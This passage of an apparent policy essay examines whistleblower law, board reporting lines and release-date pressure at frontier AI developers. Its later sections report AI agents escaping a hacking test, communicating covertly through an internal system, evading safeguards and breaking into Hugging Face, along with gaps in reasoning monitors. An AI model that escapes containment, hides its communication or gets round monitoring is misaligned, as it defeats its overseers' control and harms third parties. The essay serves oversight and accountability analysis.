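A report must still concern a breach, but the Act's duties are broad. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. A careless test that breaks no US law could therefore be a breach in Europe. An employee with reasonable grounds for her report can raise it inside the company or go straight to an authority. The directive can also protect her when she goes to the press, if she has already reported the breach and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably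 believes that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. If her employer then punishes her, it must prove that it had other, justified grounds.

The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model provider can use it to report suspected breaches, in any official EU language. They can stay anonymous and still answer the office's questions through a secure inbox.

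An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool to report a dangerous practice to European regulators, but the directive might not protect her from losing her job. It works through the national laws of EU countries, which may not cover someone who works in California under a Californian contract.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It appears to contain no whistleblower protection, so employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law is stronger than SB 53 in some respects. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even when nobody has broken a law. LawAI notes that significant harm to a single person can count as such a danger.

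Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. Since January 2025, the state's general Whistleblower Act has separately protected good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so many of their staff cannot rely on either state's law.

Congress has not yet passed a whistleblower law for AI companies. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, federal law already protects reports of a "substantial and specific" danger, but only when government employees make them. Private-sector employees have to rely on several laws that each cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would extend the danger standard to AI companies without setting a minimum number of deaths. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent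 contractors, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would also let them go to court despite a contract that requires private arbitration, and offer double back pay to those who win, but it would not offer rewards for tips.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that a single objection can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly the same protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House passed its version of the defence bill in July, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were still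 seeking additions to the year-end bill in November.

If Grassley's bill has not passed when a new Congress convenes in January 2027, it will lapse and he will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to press for frontier safety legislation, but warns that its scope and timing are uncertain because the president is from the other party.

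A federal law could also weaken protection in the states. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* described a House draft from June 2026 that would protect whistleblowers but override state laws on model development for three years. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which, according to the podcaster Rob Wiblin, would stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. The company has since said it will rewrite the part about state laws. If Congress removed those state requirements, employees in California would have fewer breaches to report, even if SB 53's whistleblower sections survived.

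### When the developer is a listed company

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after what WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) called the biggest public offering in history. Its employees can now use the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which staff at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have had for years.

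The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders, certain other kinds of fraud, or a violation of SEC rules. They can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and can win back her job and lost pay. The burden of proof is much like the one in California law.

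The report has to concern fraud or securities rules, so a danger to the public is not enough on its own. Suppose a listed developer tells investors that it continuously monitors every dangerous test, and the engineer knows about the nine days. If the gap is serious enough to matter to investors, she could report the statement as misleading. She would have a much weaker case if the company had told investors only that its safeguards might fail. The Legal 500 recounts that the SEC has charged two investment advisers over their claims about using AI. Those cases were about marketing, and a case about safety claims would be harder because people can reasonably disagree about whether a safeguard works.

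The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives people who report securities violations to the SEC a share of the penalties in large successful cases. It also protects employees from retaliation, but only if they have reported to the SEC itself. Private companies can break securities law too, which is why OpenAI's employees could go to the SEC in 2024.

Sarbanes-Oxley also requires a listed company's audit committee, a group of directors who oversee its accounts, to set up a procedure for complaints about accounting and auditing. Employees must be able to use it confidentially and anonymously. The committee's members must be independent of management, although a newly listed company has up to a year to comply fully. Anthropic is a "controlled company", which means that a single holder or group has most of the votes. This status exempts it from some Nasdaq rules on its board, but not from the rule that audit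 committee members be independent.

This gives staff a route to directors who don't run the company, which the AI companies' own policies on safety concerns do not clearly offer. But the committee has no duty to handle complaints about a broken monitor, because that is not an accounting problem. A company could choose to let staff use the same procedure for safety concerns.

Going public also changes a company's power over its employees' equity. Staff at a private company often depend on their employer to arrange a sale of their shares, so being excluded from a sale can hurt nearly as much as losing the shares. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic's employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, while most existing holders have to keep the rest for up to 180 days. After that, employees can sell their vested shares without the company's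 help, though their unvested shares remain at risk.

### The case for confidentiality

There is a serious argument for enforcing contracts even when an employee sincerely believes she should break them. If every employee could publish whatever she thought the public should know, keeping a secret would depend on the judgement of the most alarmed person who knew it. Once a way to get round a safeguard is public, courts cannot make it secret again, whereas they can compensate an employee whom a company has wrongly punished. A high legal threshold for disclosure may also keep regulators from spending time on ordinary technical disputes.

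This argument supports non-disclosure agreements but gives little support to non-disparagement clauses. A ban on repeating public facts protects the company's reputation but does nothing for security. A non-disparagement clause is easiest to defend in a settlement where both sides agree to stop attacking each other. OpenAI's standard exit agreement was harder to defend because the company pressured people to sign by threatening equity they had already earned.

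Reporting a genuine secret to a regulator is very different from publishing it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already gives people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. Congress could extend this immunity to reports of grave dangers that break no law, and companies' secrets would stay confidential.

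That solution depends on regulators who can understand a warning and act on it. LawAI argues that California's agencies still need specialised expertise, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. If an employee expects that no one in government will read her report, she has more reason to go to a journalist. The signatories of the June 2024 open letter wanted companies to tolerate this as a last resort. Companies that want to keep their secrets out of the press therefore have their own reason to support capable regulators.

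## Does bad news reach executives and the board?

Companies want employees to raise warnings internally first. This helps only if a warning reaches someone who can change the decision. Most directors never meet the engineer who found the fault and read reports about her work instead. Company rules determine who writes and receives some of these reports, but the writers still choose how much bad news to include.

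### Reporting lines at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff report their test results for a new model in a Capabilities Report. If the model seems dangerous enough, they also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each one and how well that protection works. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which advises the chief executive.

The group's members serve one-year terms and leadership decides whether to renew them, so a member who often opposes releases may not be reappointed. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also expects the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. But the company has committed to documenting the reports and the group's reasoning, so a later inquiry could find out what the group knew.

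The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports from the company's leaders and review their decisions. OpenAI said in February 2025 that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. But the framework doesn't require leaders to tell the committee when they overrule the advisory group.

The committee, which is part of the nonprofit's board, gained a stronger legal position in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that criticised the restructuring. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it had formally requested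 a delay twice. He said its requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that the committee has some influence, although outsiders don't know which models it delayed or why.

Its members are part-time directors with little time to find things out for themselves, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. All the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board when the group wrote its report. On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was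 not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. A director with his knowledge can ask better questions, but he still needs to know which issues to ask about.

Outsiders also disagree with OpenAI about who now prepares the evidence. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had given the work to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither side disputes that different people lead the work on each subject. Constantin concluded that no single team had the whole picture any more. If OpenAI's account is right, Jain should have it, though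 she depends heavily on what those leaders tell her.

Much of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI is rewriting, dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The April 2025 edition is still the fullest public account of who decides. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, refers readers to that edition for details. The newer document requires staff to present material changes in its rules to the board committee and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. It is vaguer about safety incidents, requiring staff to judge how severe an incident is and notify "appropriate internal teams", but it does not specify when the directors must be told.

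A later paper suggests that the rules may be moving toward earlier reporting. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that structured safety documentation should come before any further reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. Leadership would then get a report during training, where otherwise it might hear nothing until the tests before release.

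### Reporting lines at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, relies on two kinds of document. A Risk Report explains what the company's models can do, how they could cause harm, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for future safety work, and Anthropic assesses its own progress against them. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases.

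Anthropic's earlier rules left less to judgement. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), recounts that the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause in version 3.0, in February 2026. Employees who could once point to a missing safeguard and a rule requiring the company to stop are now more likely to be arguing about an overall assessment of risk, so it matters more whether the Risk Report is candid.

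Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to regularly brief the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors. The trustees can now also request an outside review of a Risk Report and have the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers, which could give them an account that management did not write. However, they have to suspect a problem before they request a review, and their regular briefings come from the company.

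The Roadmap shows how readers can learn little about risk even from an accurate progress report. In April Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of its goals, which were to launch some ambitious research projects and to finish an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. But a company can start a project on time and learn nothing useful from it. Anthropic has since replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

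At Google DeepMind, a Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026). A separate Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates research, projects and collaborations. Its co-chairs are the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and the vice president for responsibility, Helen King, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. The AGI Futures Council is above both bodies, and its members come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet.

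Some of Alphabet's directors therefore take part in discussions about advanced AI. Google says the council complements the launch forums, which leaves it unclear whether the council can reverse their decisions. In April, the company added a governance section to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). One critique, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed other changes but called this section thin and objected that the framework still relied on internal judgement. Of the three companies, Google DeepMind makes it hardest for outsiders to tell who can overrule whom.

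### Why reports get rosier on the way up

People are reluctant to pass on bad news even when it is not their fault. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the mum effect in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970). In their experiment, a participant learned that another participant, who had not yet arrived, should phone home about good or bad news. Participants were more willing to tell the other person that the news was good than that it was bad, though they had nothing obvious to lose by repeating either.

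Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace surveyed software project managers for *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting* (2007). They asked how often managers biased their reports to executives, in which direction and by how much. The managers' answers implied that about 40% of reports were deliberately too optimistic and about 20% deliberately too pessimistic. A manager might exaggerate problems to get more staff, or to look good when the project finishes on time.

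A manager may also honestly think a project is healthier than it is. Snow and colleagues allowed for such mistakes in a mathematical model and estimated that only 10–15% of the biased reports were accurate. In these cases, a manager judged the project too favourably and then made the report gloomier, so the two errors cancelled out. The earlier figures depend on managers admitting what they do, and no one compared the reports with the actual condition of the projects.

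Charalambos Iacovou, Ronald Thompson and Jeff Smith surveyed 561 project managers for *Selective Status Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2009). They found that optimistic reporting was associated with worse project performance, and that managers' relationships with the executives who received their reports affected how selectively they reported. Because the survey was taken at one time, it cannot show whether optimistic reporting hurt projects or whether managers of failing projects reported more optimistically because they had more to hide.

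Experiments are better at identifying causes. Bernard Tan, Smith, Keil and Ramiro Montealegre ran matched laboratory experiments in the United States and Singapore for *Reporting Bad News About Software Projects* (2003). Participants imagined that they knew a project was in trouble and decided whether to report it. They were more willing to report it if the organisation welcomed bad news, and if they could not easily hide the problem from their superiors. The second result suggests that executives who can look at the evidence directly will also get franker reports. But participants may have overestimated their willingness to speak up, because giving a real manager bad news is much harder than imagining it.

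These findings probably apply to AI companies too, because safety researchers also work for managers who control their pay and projects, and write summaries for people with little time. But the size of the effect may not be the same. No published study has measured how often these researchers soften a warning, so nobody can say that 60% of an AI company's safety reports are biased. Some conditions may make the problem smaller. Many employees can read the same code and chat channels, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni recalled in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that safety staff at OpenAI could disagree openly until the company dismissed the three of them.

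This problem could be worse for AI safety than for software deadlines, because an overconfident safety report may never be found out. A late software project eventually becomes visibly late, which exposes the manager who reported that all was well, but an unsafe model may do no harm for years, or at all. The physicist Richard Feynman met this problem when he helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Working engineers' estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight were as high as about 1 in 100, while management's were as low as 1 in 100,000. Earlier successful flights had done little to correct the managers' estimates.

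### Four people and one warning

Small losses at each level can add up. Suppose the engineer who discovered nine days of unread logs tells her team lead, and her warning then has to pass through the lead, the author of the safety report, the advisory group and the chief executive before it reaches the board. Each passes it on intact with probability 0.8, and otherwise drops it or softens it. The chance that the directors receive the original warning is

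0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

About six warnings in ten get lost or weakened, even though each person passes them on accurately four times out of five. This can happen without anyone lying. The lead who wrote "monitoring gap on some test machines, now fixed" thought the summary was fair.

If the engineer could also write to a director, her warning would have a better chance of getting through. If one in five engineers whose warnings had failed did this, and their letters always arrived intact, the chance would rise to 0.41 + (0.59 × 0.2), or about 53%. Without a direct line, getting each of the four people to pass on warnings with probability 0.9 would raise it to about 66%. A direct line would be far more valuable if most engineers used it, but the mum effect applies to them too. The engineer would also need to know that her warning had failed, which she could learn if she were able to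 read what the advisory group had received.

This calculation assumes that the four people act independently and that every project is alike. In practice, an approaching launch can make all of them less willing to pass on bad news. Suppose that on half of projects, the calm ones, everyone passes on every warning, while on the other half, the rushed ones, each person does so with probability 0.6. Each person's average is still 0.8, but 56% of warnings now arrive overall instead of 41%. On the rushed projects, where warnings are needed most, only 13% arrive.

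It also counts every dropped warning as a loss. The team lead may know that a second monitor covered the same machines, in which case she is right to stop the warning. Someone higher up can also recover lost detail by asking, for example, how long the monitoring gap lasted. Companies use summaries because a director who receives every warning from thousands of employees might miss the important one.

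### What OpenAI's directors say they were not told

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned five days later, after most of the company's employees threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Helen Toner, one of those directors, gave her reasons on the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024. She said that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied to the board. She gave three examples. The directors had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. On several occasions he had also given them inaccurate information about the company's few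 formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

Keach Hagey reported a more specific version of the third claim in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman. In her account, Altman told the board in late 2022 that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. Just after a long board meeting, another director heard from an employee that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before the safety board had approved it. Altman had not mentioned the test during the meeting.

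Bret Taylor, who by then chaired OpenAI's board, replied to the podcast that he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. He pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had found that concern about product safety or security did not motivate the old board's actions. In The Economist, he and another director, Larry Summers, rejected the claims by Toner and her former colleague Tasha McCauley, and described Altman as forthcoming in their own dealings with him. Altman said he very significantly disagreed with Toner's recollection. OpenAI told Axios that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the quickest way to set it up and was always meant to be temporary. The company has said he had no financial interest in the fund.

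Taylor's main reply does not address the question Toner raised, because the directors could have dismissed Altman for reasons other than product safety and still have received wrong information about safety processes. Taylor's and Summers's experience of Altman is also weak evidence about his conduct in 2022 and 2023, because they joined the board after the crisis, when any chief executive would have been careful to keep directors informed. Toner has an interest in justifying a decision that failed. Her statements about ChatGPT and the fund are the easiest to check against emails and board papers.

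OpenAI's failure to tell the board about ChatGPT also need not have been deceptive. OpenAI presented it as a research preview, and it used a model from a family that customers could already use in other ways. Managers who expected a minor release might not have thought to tell the board. That would be a less serious charge against Altman than lying, but the board would still have a problem, because directors who hear only about the releases managers expect to matter will miss the ones managers misjudge.

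The directors eventually heard from people inside the company without going through Altman. Toner said that two executives approached them in October 2023 with documents and screenshots about his conduct, and Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist and also a director, wrote a long memo. But the directors had built their case in private and could not persuade employees or investors when they acted on it. A board needs both confidential sources and records that it can show to other people.

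It is not yet clear whether OpenAI's current directors hear more. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the safety committee knew before the attack about earlier failures to contain models.

### Internal audit and other remedies

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, proposed internal audit as one remedy in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work. They report to the board, usually through its audit committee, rather than to the managers whose work they examine. Banks and many other large companies have had them for decades.

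Schuett's earlier paper, *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2022), describes how internal auditors would fit in with other staff. The researchers who build a model would be responsible for managing its risks. Safety and compliance teams would advise them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors would check whether both groups are doing their jobs and tell the board what they find. Schuett also suggests that whistleblowers could report to the auditors.

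An auditor might have found the engineer's problem without a warning. Comparing a list of the machines in the test with a list of the logs the monitor had read would have shown that nine days were missing. The auditor would then report the gap to the directors himself, so they would no longer depend on how a team lead worded it. Experiments by Tan and colleagues suggest that managers would have less reason to leave a gap out of their own reports if they knew that an auditor regularly made such checks.

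Schuett acknowledges that audits have several drawbacks. They create friction, because researchers have to find documents and answer questions while trying to finish a model. Senior managers may win the auditors over or steer them away from awkward subjects. The quality of an audit also depends on who does it, and somebody who can judge whether a monitor would catch a deceptive model could earn far more by building models. An AI company might therefore end up with auditors who check that forms are signed but miss dangers.

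In *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014), an article drawing on years of their research, Keil, Smith, Iacovou and Thompson argue that even an aggressive audit team cannot make up for staff who misreport or withhold information, because people who distrust auditors will tell them less. Auditors who routinely check monitoring systems probably cause less resentment than those who turn up only after a complaint, when someone is already under suspicion. Keil and his colleagues also warn that executives often ignore bad news. That warning applies to every remedy in this area. If the chief executive understands the risk and decides to accept it, a better report will not change the outcome unless the board disagrees.

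Companies face some outside pressure to adopt internal audit. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers should make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board that risk management works. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also its public summary under the code, mentions legal and compliance reviews but not internal audit. American stock exchange rules add less pressure, since the New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function but Nasdaq does not. Internal auditors may also spend their time on a company's accounts and never examine its models.

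Easier measures could come first. Whenever OpenAI's leadership overrules the advisory group, the company could require it to send the group's original text to the board committee. This would give directors few extra documents to read, and those would be the ones that matter most. People who write status reports could attach serious warnings in their original wording. That takes almost no time, although some engineers will write more dramatically if they know directors might read their warnings.

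The committee could also hire two or three technical staff of its own. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish how much money, staff and access to its technology the committee gets, and how the committee learned of recent incidents. California law requires quarterly reports to directors. These are too slow for a release two weeks away, but the board could learn from them about a problem that managers had left out of their summaries.

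## What happens when a safety warning meets a release date?

An executive who receives a clear warning may still decide there is no time to act on it. Many safety tests need a finished or nearly finished model, so they come at the end of a project, after the stages most likely to run late. By then the company may have promised the model to customers, or a rival may have announced one of its own. If training takes longer than planned and the launch date stays the same, the company has less time for testing.

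A late launch is also visible to the whole company, while a skipped test leaves no bad result for anyone to see. A manager who launches on time gets credit immediately, but one who delays the launch to run a test may never be able to show that the delay prevented anything.

### A launch in 70 days

Suppose a frontier developer plans to launch a model in 70 days. It sets aside 42 days for training, 21 for safety tests, and 7 for the safety committee's review and any fixes. Training then overruns by 14 days, a third of its planned time. The launch date doesn't move and the committee keeps its week, so the testers lose two-thirds of their time and get 7 days instead of 21.

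If each week of testing has an even chance of exposing a particular dangerous fault, three weeks of testing will miss it with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, and one week will miss it with probability 0.5. Cutting testing from three weeks to one therefore makes the company four times as likely to launch the model with the fault. In real testing, the chance of finding a fault isn't the same every week. Some faults show up on the first day, and a company with enough machines can run many automated tests at once. Other faults appear only after people have spent weeks learning how to provoke the model, and extra machines help less with those.

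Suppose the engineer who found nine days of unread logs reports them on the first day of testing, and reading them takes ten days. Under the original plan, her colleagues would finish with 11 days of testing left, and the launch would go ahead on time. Under the shortened plan, they would finish three days into the committee's week. If the committee still takes seven days, the launch will be three days late. Her managers may blame her for the delay, although the training team had already used up the time that would have prevented it.

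There are good reasons to have a launch date, but they don't justify cutting testing whenever someone else's work runs late. Testers can always think of another test, and a deadline makes them choose the ones that matter most. Executives may also sincerely believe that a less careful rival will take the lead if they wait.

### Squeezed tests at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024) recounts a Washington Post report that the company had sped through its safety tests and that leaders had kept to the release date despite employees' concerns about the time frame. An OpenAI representative told the Post that the company had "squeezed" the tests into a week. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

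Both statements could be true. Staff who work long hours can run every planned test in a week, but they would have less time to investigate surprising results, and a list of completed tests would not show that.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, down from months. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation can quickly repeat known tests on each new model, but it is less useful for finding the kind of dangers the GPT-4 tester described, which people needed time to discover.

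### Computing power for the Superalignment team

Safety researchers can also lose time waiting for computing power, because they need the same scarce processors as product teams. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over four years.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never given the team this share and had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. Jan Leike, who co-led the team and had just resigned, wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had come second to products. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. That August, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, Altman described the pledge as a commitment to give at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts across the whole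 company.

The two versions of the pledge are hard to compare. Altman's covers far more kinds of work, so OpenAI could count tests and safeguards for its existing products towards the 20%. The original promised 20% of OpenAI's 2023 computing capacity, a fixed amount that would be only 2.5% of its capacity three years later if that capacity doubled every year. OpenAI has not published figures showing how much the team received, so the dispute rests on accounts from former staff and unnamed sources.

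Platformer argued in 2024 that executives at technology companies often give a new safety team priority, then lose enthusiasm as commercial pressure grows and gradually cut its funding. A team in that position has little chance of finishing its work before a launch, even if nobody orders it to hurry.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing how well its models could hack. Two employees had warned top executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times investigation by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman (29 September; also published by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible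 so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI then added no further security measures.

The reporters saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns. It is less clear whether they also read the executives' reply or heard about it from the employees, who spoke anonymously. They do not name the executives who replied or identify the tests, and they date the emails only as "months before". Employees told them that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security, but the reporters do not say that either man wrote the reply.

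OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for them and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In the comments the newspaper quoted, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange. The Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason for caution, but OpenAI has not publicly called the messages false.

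Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, repeated the account in a 29 October letter to Altman that also asked about later dismissals. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its 31 August reply to an earlier letter. Their letter cites the Times, so it adds no independent evidence that the exchange took place.

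A separate allegation is that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests. Lawmakers asked OpenAI about this in August, citing a news agency's reporting, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. In a follow-up on 2 September, Casar (2026) wrote that no OpenAI document had described, confirmed or denied these cases. Disconnecting a monitor would be more serious than never installing one, because someone would have had to decide to do it.

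### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI's own publications support the substance of the employees' concern. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), before the breach the company used monitors to read its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during the hacking tests involved. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In October it reported that new monitors, run on a replay of the events, had raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead. Both estimates may overstate how well the monitors would have worked, since OpenAI improved them after learning what to look for.

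Staff also saw several signs of trouble without the monitors. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test and found that agents were using an internal system as a message board, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test.

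Another alert followed on 5 July, after the agents had taken control of that system. Staff took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not yet know about the message board, even though responders had identified it eight days before the second alert. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July.

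OpenAI published both accounts on 26 August. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the shorter account that they "should have", which is closer to an admission of fault. California's attorney general alleges in his lawsuit that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

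### Did the release date cause the gap?

OpenAI gives two reasons for the missing monitors, neither related to a launch. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding work rather than research, and it ran the hacking tests without its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do at full strength. Testing at full strength is a good reason to remove a safeguard that makes a model refuse a task, but a poor reason to leave out a monitor, which can watch a model without affecting its performance.

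The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. No launch depended on its results, which counts against the simplest explanation, that executives rushed a product through its tests and it escaped. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was commercial. If executives accepted weak monitoring to release products on time, they might also have accepted it for research models that used the same test systems, but neither the Times nor OpenAI has shown that this happened.

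It is also uncertain whether listening to the two employees would have prevented the breach. A monitor would probably have produced an earlier alert, but responders did get an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) blamed a greedy company and called for its management to be replaced. The evidence supports a narrower criticism. If the Times account is accurate, executives knew of a weakness in their monitoring and put the schedule first, and the company later suffered a breach in tests where the monitoring had that weakness. The full emails could show whether the employees meant the same tests, what they asked for and how many days it would have added to the schedule.

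The Times also reported that the security company Hacktron demonstrated a way into OpenAI's systems in July. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that Hacktron's researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. This suggests that OpenAI sometimes reacted defensively to bad news at first, but it is little evidence of how release dates affect those reactions, because no launch depended on the answer.

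### OpenAI's pauses

After the breach, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in August in reinforcement learning on models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It cited the breach and the capabilities of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as reasons for stronger safeguards. It moved staff to security and safety work and reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a figure. OpenAI publicly attributed the decision to the company as a whole and did not say who made it.

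OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company disclosed that the model was less monitorable than its predecessors, meaning that its written reasoning showed humans less of what it was doing. Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, asked in a letter to Altman why OpenAI had released such a model weeks after the company's agents had evaded its safeguards. OpenAI had promised to monitor the reasoning of Astra-class models whenever they use tools inside the company. This monitoring is a real safeguard, but it is weaker if the reasoning reveals less.

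Later that month, OpenAI found that its latest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet. A review of older records revealed other cases nobody had noticed. The company stopped training its most capable models, and its leaders later said it had accepted a serious competitive disadvantage by doing so, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. At the end of November, it was unclear whether the pause had ended.

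On 28 September OpenAI also said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Times attributed the decision to security concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI has not disclosed the financial cost of the decision or which executive or committee made it.

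### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, the company said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Pausing these environments, which are simulated settings where models practise tasks, slows development but doesn't necessarily change an announced release date.

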